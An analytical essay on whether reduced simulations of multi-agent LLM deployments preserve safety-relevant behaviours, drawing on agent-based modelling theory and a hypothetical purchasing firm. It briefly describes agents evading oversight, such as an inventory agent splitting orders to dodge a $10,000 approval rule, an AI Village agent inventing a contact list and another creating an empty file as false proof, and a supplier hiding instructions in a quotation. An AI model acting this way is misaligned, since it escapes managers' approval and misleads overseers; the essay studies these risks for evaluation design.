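# Do simplified simulations of multi-agent AI deployments preserve the behaviours that safety evaluations depend on?

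## What is being simplified, and what a safety evaluation needs from it

A multi-agent deployment is a group of AI agents that work in the same setting, where one agent's actions can change what another does or knows. Most such agents today are LLM agents: a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, joined to tools, memory and instructions so that it can act over many steps. Organisations usually want to test a deployment before launching it, and they mostly do so with a simulation that is smaller, cheaper or simpler than the full system. The open question is whether the simulation behaves like the full system in the ways that matter for safety.

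Agent-based modelling is much older than multi-agent AI deployments. An agent-based model is a computer simulation that derives the behaviour of a whole system from the actions and interactions of its individual agents. Gallagher and Bryson (2017), in *Agent-based Modelling*, describe one of the first, which Thomas Schelling built in the 1970s from dimes and pennies on graph paper. A coin moved if most of its immediate neighbours were of the other kind, and after a number of moves the two kinds had separated. As a model of housing, it leaves out nearly everything. Gallagher and Bryson regard that as normal, since any abstraction loses detail and the modeller has to choose which detail to lose. Modellers have long disagreed about whether to start with a simple model and add detail (KISS) or start with a detailed one and remove it (KIDS). Gallagher and Bryson also distinguish verification,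 which is checking whether the program runs as designed, from validation, which is checking whether it models the target system, the real system under study.

For a safety evaluation, the target system is the real or planned deployment. A reduced model is a simulation that omits or simplifies parts of the target system or of a more detailed simulation. Where the target system ends is partly a matter of judgement. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia warn in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that a firm may think it controls every agent when its own agents are talking to a supplier's or customer's agent. Their consultations with industry also suggest that, as of mid-2026, few organisations deliberately connect their agents to one another, with coding tools the main exception. An evaluator will therefore often have no running system to compare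 the simulation with.

Testing fewer agents can change the structure of the system as well as its size. Suppose a firm plans to deploy 100 purchasing agents that find suppliers, compare prices and place orders, and each agent exchanges messages with 10 others. The firm tests 5. Even if all five can talk to one another, each has only 4 contacts, and the test has 10 links where the deployment will have 500. News can reach every agent directly in the test, but needs at least two hand-offs to reach them all in the deployment.

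### The usual simplifications

The number of agents is only the most visible thing an evaluator can cut. In the purchasing firm, the common economies might look like this:

| Simplification | In the test | In the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer agents | 5 | 100 |
| Identical agents | One model, one set of instructions | Different models and instructions by department |
| Cheaper or scripted agents | A small model, or a script that always takes the lowest bid | The expensive model the firm has bought |
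| Shorter runs | Twenty orders, then a fresh start | Months of accumulated memory |
| Simpler communication links | A form with item, price and date | Free text and shared files |
| Imitated tools | A mock supplier site that never fails | Real sites with outages and stale prices |
| Absent humans | Nobody approves or overrules an order | Managers who do both, with varying attention |
| Absent attackers | Honest quotations only | A supplier who hides instructions in a quotation |

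*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), an earlier report from the same institute, describes simulation as the main method of testing before deployment. It also lists simplifications that can create blind spots: testing one agent's design in isolation, limiting the available actions and tools, using game-like scenarios, observing for too short a time, and giving the agents neatly structured information. According to the report, a full simulation contains the environment, the agents, the infrastructure connecting them and the controls governing them.

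The 2026 report recommends starting tests with few agents and a limited set of actions. This is a reasonable first stage, but it becomes a problem when a firm stops there and treats the result as a forecast. Tests can make a system look either worse or better than it would in deployment. A test without managers may look worse, because in the deployment someone would have caught the mistake. A closely watched pilot can look better, since Reid and colleagues note that extra human oversight may mask coordination problems that appear once the humans step back.

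### Six failure modes, and what could hide them

The 2025 report covers agents controlled by one organisation, as in the purchasing firm, and describes six failure modes, each with an invented example. It only briefly links these failures to particular simplifications, warning that testing agents in isolation may miss monoculture collapse and that short tests may miss behaviour that emerges once agents adapt to one another. The other pairings of failure and simplification below are inferences from how each failure works.

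In a *cascading reliability failure*, one agent makes an error and later agents act on it. For example, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K on a bar chart as 105K, a procurement agent orders material for 105,000 units, and the planning and logistics agents rearrange the factory and book trucks to match. This chain needs only four agents, so a small test could show it. A test is more likely to miss the failure because its data is too clean than because it has too few agents. If it supplies tidy tables where the deployment has charts and scanned quotations, the first misreading never happens. The number of agents still affects how often errors occur. If each agent independently makes one serious error per hundred working days, five agents will produce at least one on about 5 per cent of days, and 100 agents on about 63 per cent. Later agents may not correct many of these errors. In a study by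 Barrak, cited by Reid and colleagues in 2026, a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence, and the downstream agents corrected only a small fraction of upstream errors.

*Communication failures* occur when a message loses or changes its meaning. For example, an agent that manages an electricity grid reports a substation as "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. A public-communications agent takes this to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. A test that replaces free text with forms leaves little room for such a misunderstanding. The 2026 report recommends structured forms as a safeguard, so this simplification does no harm if the deployed agents will use the same forms. Otherwise, the firm has tested a safer system than the one it plans to run.

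*Monoculture collapse* happens when agents that share a base model, or similar training, fail on the same input at the same time, so their agreement proves little. In the report's example, five fraud-detection agents all pass a new scheme because they share one blind spot. Identical test agents are the right choice if the firm will run 100 copies of one model, since a mixed group would hide the danger, but they may exaggerate it if the firm will run a mixture. Even a mixture gives only partial protection. Kim and colleagues, cited in the 2026 report, evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Leaving out attackers also matters, because fraudsters search for the blind spot and a routine set of test cases may never expose it.

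*Conformity bias*, in which agents revise their answers towards what the others appear to think, can also produce false consensus, but only if the agents communicate. The five-agent test could hide this effect because a dissenter faces at most four others who agree, compared with up to ten in the deployment. Short runs could also hide it, because the pressure to conform builds over rounds. But in a fully connected group of five, one confident agent can reach everyone at once, so the small test might overstate the problem.

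An agent has a *deficient theory of mind* when it fails to work out what other agents know, want or are about to do. In the report's hypothetical example, demand for retro games consoles is forecast to surge. The inventory agent orders heavily, assuming current prices will hold, while the pricing agent raises them by 250 per cent, and the stock arrives just as demand collapses. A test group with one shared chat could hide this weakness because each agent can read what the others are doing instead of inferring it, and scripted partners make the inference too easy.

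*Mixed-motive dynamics* arise when agents with individually sensible goals produce a bad joint result. For example, one agent's goal is to keep the shelves full, and another's is to limit the cash tied up in stock. The cash-flow agent requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, and the inventory agent responds by splitting its orders into $9,999 purchases. A script that always places the same order would never split its orders. A mock ordering tool might not allow splitting, and twenty orders may be too few for the behaviour to develop.

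### Imitating people and testing AI agents

Much of the published criticism of LLM simulation concerns a different use, in which social scientists have LLM agents stand in for people to study echo chambers, social norms or the spread of opinion. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) covers only agents that serve as proxies for individual humans. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) excludes systems designed for task completion or evaluation, and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) makes a similar exclusion. The obvious worry about a simulated voter is that a language model may not resemble a voter at all. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) notes that LLM agents tend to behave like an "average persona", which makes a simulated society less varied than a human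 one.

When a firm tests AI agents, that worry mostly doesn't apply, because the simulated agent can be the deployed model itself, with the same instructions and tools. An average persona doesn't distort the simulation if the deployment will consist of 100 copies of it. But the test may still differ from the deployment in its scale, its mix of agents, the history they bring and the surroundings they act in.

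An agent's decisions depend on the messages and changes that came before, so it may act quite differently after several rounds than it did at the start. The 2026 report retells a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, while humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. An evaluator who cleared the memory and files after each task would have removed what sustained the error.

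A simulation can also easily lose the advantage of using the real model. Reid and colleagues advise configuring simulated agents exactly as the firm will deploy them since, they argue, a reworded prompt or an added tool effectively makes a different agent. Substituting a cheaper model is a far larger change than either. The social scientists' worry still applies in full wherever a test uses language models to play the managers, customers or suppliers.

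### What it means to preserve a behaviour

A reduced model preserves a behaviour if it shows that behaviour under the same conditions as the target system, within a stated tolerance. A claim of preservation is meaningful only if it names the behaviour, the conditions and the tolerance. The behaviour should be safety-relevant, meaning that its presence or frequency would change a safety decision. For the purchasing firm, the behaviour might be that at least 20 of the 100 agents act on the same false price within a day. The conditions might be ordinary trading with no attacker, and the tolerance might be that the rate in the test is within a factor of two of the rate in deployment.

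Twenty agents out of 100 is the same proportion as one out of five, but one agent acting on a false price is an individual mistake rather than a collective one. The firm has to decide what would count as the same behaviour in a group of five, because this cannot be determined statistically.

The firm also has to decide what kind of agreement it needs. The least demanding kind is agreement on whether the behaviour can occur at all. Seeing it once in a faithful test shows that it can. Not seeing it is much weaker evidence that it can't, since a failure that occurs in 2 per cent of runs will be absent from all of 50 independent runs about 36 per cent of the time. Multiplying the measured failure rate by a safety factor, as Reid and colleagues suggest, still gives zero if the measured rate is zero. If the firm wants to weigh expected losses against savings, it needs the test to get the frequency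 right too. For a design choice, it may be enough to get the direction of change right, for instance whether giving each agent more contacts makes false prices spread more or less.

Often, though, the firm most wants to know how a safeguard would change the behaviour. A simulation can match the real deployment when no safeguard is applied and still get the safeguard's effect wrong. For example, a simulation with scripted buyers might closely reproduce the firm's usual spending but show the $10,000 approval rule working perfectly, because the scripted buyers never split an order to stay under the limit. Testing the safeguard on one agent at a time is not enough either. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of agents that compete for resources, pass work along and decide collectively, concludes that existing agent-level safeguards cannot by themselves prevent the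 group failures it describes.

An experiment from the 1990s shows that two models can agree in one of these ways but not in another. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, tried to reproduce a simple model of cultural change inside Sugarscape, a richer simulated society. In the simple model, each agent on a square grid has several cultural traits and copies traits from its neighbours, more often from those already similar to it. The run stops when every pair of neighbours shares all their traits or none, and the modeller counts the distinct cultural regions left. With 25 and 100 agents, the two models' results were statistically indistinguishable. With 400 agents, the simple model averaged 16.25 regions and the Sugarscape version 9.23. The team traced the gap to the order in which agents acted, a detail they had thought too small to fix. Sugarscape let every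 agent act once before any acted again, while the simple model picked an agent at random each time.

In both models, however, the number of regions rose between 25 and 100 agents and fell again by 400. Axtell and colleagues therefore distinguished "distributional equivalence", where the two sets of results are statistically indistinguishable, from the weaker "relational equivalence", where the models agree on how one quantity changes with another. (Their strictest standard, numerical identity, can't be expected of models that involve chance.) The same pattern shows the risk of relying on small tests, since anyone who had stopped at 100 agents would have predicted more regions at 400. Changing which agents could meet had a larger effect, almost eliminating the diversity that the original model was built to study. When the 100 agents could move about, the average number of regions dropped from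 around 20 to 1.1, and when the team paired them at random, each of the ten runs ended with a single culture.

Axtell and colleagues also caution that the usual statistical test assumes two models agree until the data show a difference, so the fewer runs an investigator makes, the easier it is to declare a match. They thought it more promising to decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger.

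## Simple or descriptive models, and the role of context

As the Sugarscape comparison showed, a detail that seems too small to matter can change a model's results. No modeller can include every such detail, so the starting point matters. A modeller following KISS ("keep it simple, stupid") starts with a simple model and adds detail only when forced to, while one following KIDS ("keep it descriptive, stupid") starts with a descriptive model and removes detail only where the model and the evidence justify it.

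### Axelrod's case for simplicity

In *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, Axelrod (2005) bases the case for KISS more on the people who use models than on the things they model. Researchers and their readers can only keep so much in their heads. When a simulation produces a surprising result, they can work out which assumption produced it much more easily if they understand everything in the model. A surprise can also come from a programming error. Axelrod once spent several weeks finding out whether a counterintuitive result was a real consequence of his model or a bug, and he says that checking a program is often substantially more work than writing it. He also argues that other researchers have a realistic chance of rebuilding a simple model and extending it.

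Axelrod's example is Schelling's model of housing. In Axelrod's version, a family moves only if more than a third of its immediate neighbours are of a different type, and very segregated neighbourhoods form from a random start even though everyone is somewhat tolerant. The model is short enough for a reader to compare accounts of it, and they differ. A family with eight neighbours moves once three of them are different under Axelrod's rule, five under the rule that Gallagher and Bryson describe, and six under the rule in *Different Modelling Purposes* (Edmonds, Le Page and colleagues, 2019), where families want 30 per cent of their neighbours to be like themselves. All three accounts report segregation, so the discrepancy does little harm here, but a reader might never notice a similar one in a model with forty rules.

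Axelrod limits his argument for simplicity to models that aim to deepen our understanding of some fundamental process. He says a simulation that forecasts interest rates three months ahead may need quite complicated assumptions, and one that trains a supertanker's crew needs accuracy more than simplicity. Like the supertanker's owner, a firm testing 100 purchasing agents before launch wants to know about one particular system, so it can't defend a five-agent test just by appealing to KISS.

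### Edmonds and Moss's case for description

*From KISS to KIDS* (Edmonds and Moss, 2005) recommends starting with the model that relates most directly to the target system, and drawing on the widest possible range of evidence, including anecdotes and expert opinion. Modellers can remove detail later, for instance if the model behaves much the same without it. KIDS therefore allows simple models, but anyone who wants to remove something has to justify it.

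Their example is a model of household water demand. Barthélémy, who worked with both of them on the subject, explains in *Scenarios of Water Demand Forecast* why the usual forecasts had disappointed. Kielder, the largest reservoir in England, was sized for a predicted rise in demand that didn't happen. Statistical models linking demand to outside factors such as the weather tended to work only for the period their data came from. One researcher he cites found that the better a model fitted its original data, the worse it predicted. Barthélémy suspects such models predict poorly because they don't represent how households behave or interact.

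In the version he describes, each agent is a household on a grid and can see what nearby households do. Its water demand is the total across its appliances, calculated from how often it uses each one and how much water each use takes. Every month it chooses among the habits it remembers and those it currently observes. Important memories fade more slowly than others. Some households mainly follow their own past practice, some their neighbours and some the water authority.

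The authority is also an agent. When a drought reaches its second month, it multiplies the average frequency of use and the average volume per use each by the square root of the proportion of moisture left in the soil, and broadcasts the results as advice. If 64 per cent of the moisture is left, both figures fall to 80 per cent of their averages, so the recommended consumption falls to 64 per cent of the average. The weather data come from records from Lancing in West Sussex between 1980 and 1997, followed by simulated data based on a climate scenario. New appliances and regulations enter the model on set dates.

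Some of this structure comes from evidence that a simpler starting model would leave out. In the drought of 1995, households cut their water use when the authorities asked them to. Some returned to normal use after learning that the authorities hadn't followed the proper procedures, then cut back again when the request was repeated with an assurance that it was legitimate. Monthly consumption figures might show the fall and the rebound, but not the reason for them. The model can partly represent this response because each simulated household weighs a message according to its source.

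The other evidence is statistical. Changes in real water consumption include more very small and very large ones than a bell curve would have. If 100 similar households each vary by 20 per cent around their usual use, independently of one another, their changes tend to cancel out, so their total varies by only about 2 per cent and its distribution is close to a bell curve. Households that copy their neighbours can all change together. Edmonds and Moss (2005), in *Sociology and simulation*, report that suitably structured agent-based models reproduce both the excess of extreme changes and their tendency to cluster, when the agents influence one another as real people do. A modeller who started with independent households could keep adding rainfall, income and prices without being forced to add influence between neighbours.

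This is a good argument for including social influence, but it doesn't show that the rest of the model is right. Barthélémy himself lists three processes that could generate such a distribution, so a model can pass the test with the wrong process. The square-root rule also looks chosen for convenience rather than observed, since even a modeller committed to evidence has to make assumptions where there is none.

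### How each approach can go wrong

In *The Room Around the Elephant* (2017), Edmonds argues against the common defence of simple models as more general. Adding the details of one case may make a model less general, he argues, but removing details doesn't make it more general, because the modeller can't know in advance which ones are safe to remove. He gives the example of a linear model stripped of its variables so that only the constant remains, which is simpler but true almost nowhere. Similarly, a script that always takes the lowest bid describes one unusually rigid buyer rather than purchasing in general.

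Detailed models have the opposite weakness in that they can fit almost anything. Edmonds and colleagues are particularly wary of "free parameters", numbers that nobody could determine by measuring the target system, such as a setting in an agent's learning rule. With enough of these, a modeller can adjust the output until it matches the data and learn very little from the match. They also distinguish KIDS from the habit of making a model resemble how one *thinks* things are. That habit also adds detail, but without the evidence, and I suspect modellers find it hard to tell which of the two they are doing.

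The work of checking a model also grows quickly as details are added. Ten details that a modeller can switch on or off give 1,024 versions of the model. Axelrod recommends several dozen runs of each version, because chance alone makes runs differ, and 36 runs of each makes 36,864 in total. Changing one detail at a time needs only 11 versions and 396 runs, so most people will do that.

Changing one detail at a time can mislead both kinds of modeller. Suppose that in the purchasing firm a false price spreads and lasts only if the agents both share their notes and keep them overnight. A KISS modeller starts with neither feature and tries adding each one separately. With sharing alone, the error disappears when the notes are lost each evening, and with overnight memory alone, it stays with one agent. The modeller therefore leaves both features out, and the resulting simple model never shows the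 failure.

A KIDS modeller would start with both features and see the false price spread, but could make a different mistake. Suppose a manager's approval and an automatic price check each catch the same errors. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so the modeller may conclude that neither matters and drop both. The reduced model then shows failures that the real system would have prevented. This mistake is easy to notice because the model's behaviour changes as soon as both safeguards are gone. The KISS modeller gets no comparable warning, which is a fairly strong reason to start a safety evaluation with the descriptive model when the firm has the resources.

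More detail doesn't necessarily mean richer behaviour. In *Simple or complicated agent-based models?* (2016), Sun, Lorscheid and colleagues distinguish how complicated a model's structure is from how complex its behaviour is, and show that the relation between them is not linear. Schelling's model has almost no structure yet produces intricate patterns, while a purchasing simulation with a thousand rules might place the same order every morning. Sun and colleagues advise making a model as simple as possible but as complicated as the research question requires, which is hard to dispute but not much help on its own. They also recommend building models in steps, from separate modules, and using pattern-oriented modelling. In this method, as Edmonds and colleagues explain, a model should reproduce several observed patterns at once, usually three to five, because a single pattern is easy to match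 by accident.

Sun and colleagues also warn about "mid-level" models, which mix stylised and empirical parts. Many tests of AI agents fit that description. The purchasing agent may be the real one, with its real instructions, while the suppliers, the faults and the demand for goods are invented. People may then trust a result because the agent is realistic, even though the result depends mostly on the invented suppliers.

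### What the model is for

Edmonds and colleagues judge a model by how well it serves a stated purpose. They argue that anyone who uses the same code for a new purpose has to justify it again. They discuss seven purposes and, more tentatively, which modelling strategies suit each. The last column of this table applies their scheme to the purchasing firm.

| Purpose | What the model must do | Strategy that suits it | Example |
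|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Anticipate data the modeller doesn't yet know | Mainly KISS, with few parameters | How often will false prices spread next month? |
| Explanation | Trace a possible causal chain to observed results | KIDS | Why did the agents over-order in March? |
| Description | Record what matters in a particular case | KIDS | A reconstruction of the March incident |
| Theoretical exposition | Establish how some mechanisms behave in general | KISS | How does the number of contacts affect the spread of errors? |
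| Illustration | Make an idea clear with an example | KISS | Five agents convince one another of a false price |
| Analogy | Offer an informal way of thinking | KISS | False prices as an infection |
| Social learning | Help a group reach a shared understanding | Something in between | Managers act out a supplier failure |

Much of the dispute goes away once we distinguish the purposes that models serve. Edmonds and colleagues class Schelling's model as an illustration. People had assumed that the sharp segregation in Chicago must come from strong racial discrimination, and the model showed that weak preferences could be enough to produce it. It didn't show what had happened in Chicago. A simple model can illustrate a possibility like this very well, but a model meant to explain how households respond to a drought needs evidence about households.

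The two camps still disagree about prediction, though. Axelrod thinks a predictive model may need complicated assumptions, although he defends KISS. Although Edmonds helped to coin KIDS, he and his colleagues give simplicity a role in prediction and give description only a small one. They reason that people arrive at predictive models by trial and error, and that it is hard to correct a program one doesn't understand. It is also easier to work out how uncertain a forecast is when the model has few parameters. They cite the election forecaster Nate Silver, who keeps his models fairly simple but builds in facts he can be sure of, such as how the electoral college works. His approach depends on having repeated elections to learn from.

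The kind of model a safety evaluation needs depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. To show that purchasing agents *can* persuade one another to accept a false price, an illustration is enough if the agents and their setting are sufficiently realistic. To claim that this will happen in fewer than 1 per cent of weeks, the evaluator needs a predictive model. To claim that it happens because the agents trust old notes, and that deleting the notes would stop it, the evaluator needs both an explanation and a prediction of how the system would behave without the notes.

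Most launch decisions depend on claims about frequency or safeguards, which are hard to support. Edmonds and colleagues ask for several successful predictions of data that the modeller didn't know at the time. They don't accept holding back part of an existing dataset as a substitute, because modellers tend to adjust or select their models until the models fit that part too. They cite a 1983 re-evaluation of 40 econometric models, 37 of which failed completely on new data from the series they were meant to predict. A firm launching its first group of purchasing agents has no record of successful predictions. Its simulation may still reveal a failure and suggest a cause, but any failure rate it produces is provisional.

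A model built for one purpose can easily end up being used for another. In 1972 a group working for the Club of Rome published a model of world population and resources that illustrated how delayed feedback could end in collapse. Edmonds and colleagues say that readers widely took it as a prediction, partly because the book often blurred the difference between the model's variables and the real quantities. Modellers working in the Cévennes in France handled a change of purpose better. Farmers there had used a model in role-playing sessions about pine trees invading their pastures. When the farmers asked to use it to plan their land management, the modellers built a new version with finer spatial detail. Edmonds and colleagues generally prefer separate but related models to a single model for every purpose, for instance a descriptive model and simpler approximations of it, as researchers have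 tried with models of voting.

### When the background changes

A model with a clear purpose can still fail if someone applies it in the wrong context. The context is the set of background conditions that the model holds fixed or leaves out, but that may affect its results. Edmonds (2020), in *How Social Simulation Could Help Social Science Deal with Context*, gives the example of stock-market traders, who may chase profits and accept high risks when prices are rising. When prices are falling, they fear for their jobs and may care more about not being the worst performer in the group. A fishing crew may likewise coordinate quite differently in calm weather than when a storm approaches. Edmonds stresses that the whole process changes in such cases, so adjusting a number in the calm-weather model won't turn it into a model of the storm.

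He describes three ways researchers avoid the problem. One is to fit a single model to data from many situations and treat the remaining variation as noise. If a factor raises an outcome in two-thirds of cases and lowers it in the rest, the average may show a modest benefit, but a policy based on that average will do harm in a third of cases.

The purchasing firm could make this mistake when it decides how many contacts each agent should have. Suppose that on ordinary days, when supplier websites work, raising the number from 4 to 10 cuts the share of agents holding a false price from 6 per cent to 2 per cent. An agent with more contacts is more likely to hear from one that has just checked the price. When the websites are down, no agent can check, so the extra contacts only spread false prices, and the share rises from 10 per cent to 40 per cent.

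If the websites are down on one day in ten, the average effect is a fall of 0.6 percentage points, and extra contacts look slightly beneficial. If they are down on one day in five, the average effect is a rise of 2.8 points. The agents are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of days. The average effect is zero when the websites are down on about 12 per cent of days, but that figure doesn't predict how the agents will behave on any particular day.

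The problem is harder to see if the firm tests only with a mock website that never fails, because website access is then the same in every run and no analysis of the results can show that it matters. The benefit of extra contacts still depends on access, and once access varies, it helps determine whether a false price dies out or spreads. The firm could reasonably keep the simple mock site if it claimed only that extra contacts help while the websites are working. Simulation specialists call such a stated range of inputs, conditions and measurements an experimental frame.

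Another way to avoid context is to assume that one model of behaviour holds everywhere. Edmonds accuses economists of this when they treat every decision as a comparison of expected benefits, and agent-based modellers when they give their agents one simple rule for all circumstances. He accepts that people have roughly the same nervous system, but points out that it needs years of training and that people learn different strategies for different situations. Similarly, 100 purchasing agents may run on the same language model, but what each does still depends on its instructions, its memory and the messages it has just received. An evaluator who tests the real model doesn't have to write one rule for everything, but won't learn how the agents behave in a shortage unless the test includes one.

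The remaining way is to describe a single case so fully that it becomes unique, and to draw no wider conclusion. Edmonds considers this easy to defend because generalising is risky, but he points out that knowledge is useful only if we have some idea when it applies. A detailed account of the AI Village's search for a non-existent list may disprove the idea that agents always correct one another. To help the purchasing firm, it would also have to suggest which conditions let the error persist, so the firm could look for them in its own system.

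### Whether LLM agents are too detailed to model with

LLM agents might seem to settle the argument in favour of KIDS, since they can talk, remember and respond to circumstances without anyone writing a rule for each. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, argue that this realism can make a simulation worse. Their case is a thought experiment based on the Bass model, a standard account of how new products spread:

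f(t) = [p + q × F(t)] × [1 − F(t)]

Here F(t) is the share of people who have adopted the product, and f(t) is the rate at which new people adopt it. The number p measures outside influence such as advertising, and q measures the influence of other adopters. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.15, adoption starts at 1 per cent of the population per time step and peaks at about 4.3 per cent, when just under half have adopted. Raising q makes the later growth steeper, which is easy to understand because q measures the influence of people who have already adopted.

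Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the equation with 100 LLM agents, including an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. The first problem is that a step in the Bass model often stands for a year, but a conversation lasts minutes, so one chat has to represent a year of changing opinions. Left alone, the agents may talk about the weather or never stop talking. If the modeller limits the conversation and tells them to discuss the product, their decision to adopt it starts to look staged. Giving them explicit criteria for that decision makes the conversation unnecessary.

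Stony's character is also hard to model. One cheerful anecdote shouldn't make him abandon a lifetime of caution, but he should be able to change his mind over twenty years. When the simulation produces a curve, the modeller has thousands of pages of dialogue and no equivalent of q to adjust. Zeng and colleagues call the result an "uncanny valley" because the agents are too detailed to make the mechanism clear and too artificial to count as realistic people. Such a model lacks both the clarity Axelrod wanted and the evidence Edmonds and Moss asked for.

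Zeng and colleagues qualify this argument by attributing the dilemmas to a mismatch between language models and some modelling purposes, not to an inherent fault in the models. Of the seven purposes they consider, they rate LLM agents as strong for social learning, weak for explanation and mixed for prediction. They think the agents work best where language itself matters, conversations run in natural time, roles stay stable and the behaviour of the whole system isn't the focus. They expect these ratings to change as the technology develops.

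A further reply applies when the target system itself consists of LLM agents. Two purchasing agents negotiate at the same speed in a faithful test as in the deployment, so the test doesn't have to compress a year into a chat. If the firm will cut off conversations after ten turns, the test should too. Explicit rules in the instructions are part of the system. The firm needs to know if a purchasing agent drops its caution after one persuasive message. In this case, the agent itself is better evidence than any description of it could be, although the evaluator still needs evidence about the suppliers, the managers and the faults.

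The results are still hard to interpret, and this matters more here because group behaviour is what the evaluator wants to study. Because engineers built the system, an evaluator can change the number of contacts, clear the memory or swap the language model, and then run the test again. Zeng and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they say that the lack of clear controls makes systematic experiments almost impossible. But the evaluator can't easily trace the result to a known assumption inside the agent, as Axelrod wanted. The instructions may fit on one page, but the behaviour also depends on a vast number of parameters that the model learned in training. If doubling the contacts doubles the number of false prices, the firm has learned something about this version of the agent, but without knowing why, it has little reason to expect the same from the next version.

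## Mathematical conditions for preserving a behaviour

A finding about one version of an agent under one range of conditions can still be reliable if the evaluator states the version and the range. Simulation theorists have worked out what that statement should contain, and which mathematical conditions guarantee that a reduced model agrees with a more detailed one. Systems of LLM agents usually break these mathematical conditions, but knowing which one fails helps an evaluator see which behaviours a small test is likely to miss.

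### Experimental frames

*Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V of Large Scale Complex Simulation* (Zeigler and Sarjoughian, 2002) uses wildfires to show that an experimental frame, the stated range within which a model should hold, depends on what the modeller wants to find out. A crew fighting a fire enters the current fuel, wind and terrain, and wants a detailed map of where the fire will be in about five hours. People planning fire prevention need to cover a wider area in less detail. They simulate a range of lightning strikes and weather with different fire breaks, and may record only whether the fire reached the houses. A coarse model could rank the fire breaks correctly but lack the detail the crew needs.

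For the purchasing firm, a frame might specify working supplier websites, no attackers, between 4 and 10 contacts per agent, a run of one day, and the number of agents holding a false price at the end. The frame should also include the background conditions that Edmonds calls context. A narrower frame makes it easier to find a valid model, because there are fewer experiments in which the model and the system could give different results, but it supports fewer claims.

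Zeigler and Sarjoughian distinguish several strengths of validity. A model has replicative validity if it matches the system, within a tolerance, in every experiment that the frame allows. Preserving a safety-relevant behaviour is replicative validity limited to that behaviour. Predictive validity also requires that the model, once set to the system's current state, match behaviour that nobody has observed yet. Structural validity also requires the model to go through the same steps as the system, component by component. They warn that a very detailed model can be badly wrong if some of its components work differently from the real ones, although people often take detail as a sign of validity.

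### Simplify then run, or run then simplify

In the late 1960s, Zeigler and Weinberg built a computer model of the bacterium *E. coli*, which contains more than 3,000 kinds of molecule. They merged the molecules into a small number of chemical pools and needed to know when the merged model would still behave like the cell. Zeigler and Weinberg (1970), in *System Theoretic Analysis of Models*, answer with the idea of a homomorphism. Let *s* be a state of the detailed model, F the rule that moves the detailed model forward one step, h the simplification, and f the reduced model's own rule. The simplification is a homomorphism if, for every state *s*,

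h(F(s)) = f(h(s))

A modeller can run the detailed model for one step and then simplify the result, or simplify first and then run the reduced model for one step. If both orders give the same reduced state from every starting state, they also agree after any number of steps.

Suppose the simplification keeps only the number of purchasing agents that hold a false price. If each erring agent passes the price to one new colleague a day, the number doubles daily, so f(n) = 2n and the condition holds. This stops being true above 50 agents, when too few new colleagues are left. Now suppose that only the head buyer passes prices on, and passes them to everyone. If one agent is wrong today, 100 will be wrong tomorrow if that agent is the head buyer, and only one otherwise, so no rule based on the number alone can be right in both cases.

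Zeigler and Weinberg accept that in practice the condition may hold only approximately, and only for the states that experiments can reach. One of their simplifications involves a cell enzyme that turns substance A into substance B. The enzyme has three forms, with zero, one or two molecules of B attached. These forms work at different speeds, so a model that keeps only the total amount of enzyme can't be exact for every mixture of them. But in a steady state, the amount of B fixes the proportions of the three forms, so the modeller can use a single average speed. That average may be wrong once something disturbs the proportions. An evaluator who merges careful and careless purchasing agents into one average agent takes the same risk, because a safeguard that mostly catches the careless ones changes the mix.

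Davis and Zeigler, in *Multi-resolution Modeling and Integrated Families of Models*, apply the same test to military simulations. They also consider a stricter test, in which the modeller has to recover the detailed final state from the reduced state. This usually fails because the simplification discards information. If a run ends with 20 agents holding a false price, the modeller can't tell from that count which 20 they are. Davis and Zeigler add that a simplification may be valid only in one operating region. A simple model of a fluid can work while the fluid flows smoothly and fail once it becomes turbulent, so the experimental frame has to exclude turbulence.

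### When a modeller can merge states

Systems that involve chance need a version of this condition for probabilities. A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. If each of 100 agents either holds a false price or doesn't, the chain has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Tracking only how many agents hold a false price would reduce these to 101.

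The chain is "lumpable" if the merged version is still a Markov chain. Banisch and Lima (2012), in *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks*, give the exact condition. Let P(x, y) be the probability of moving from configuration x to configuration y. For any two merged states A and B, the total

Σ P(x, y), summed over every y in B,

has to be the same for every x in A. In other words, configurations that the modeller treats as the same must have the same chances of what happens next.

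Their example is the voter model, in which each agent holds one of two opinions. At every step, chance picks an agent and one of its contacts, and the agent adopts the contact's opinion. Take three agents, two holding opinion black and one holding opinion white, and ask how likely they are to agree on black after one step. The answer may depend on who the dissenter is:

| Agent still holding white | All three agents linked | Link between agents 2 and 3 cut |
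|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Agent 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

When all three agents are linked, the number of black opinions is enough to predict what happens next. Once a link is cut, "two black, one white" covers states that can develop differently. The modeller can fix this by also recording whether agent 1 disagrees with both other agents. This gives six merged states, compared with four for the simple count and eight for the full model.

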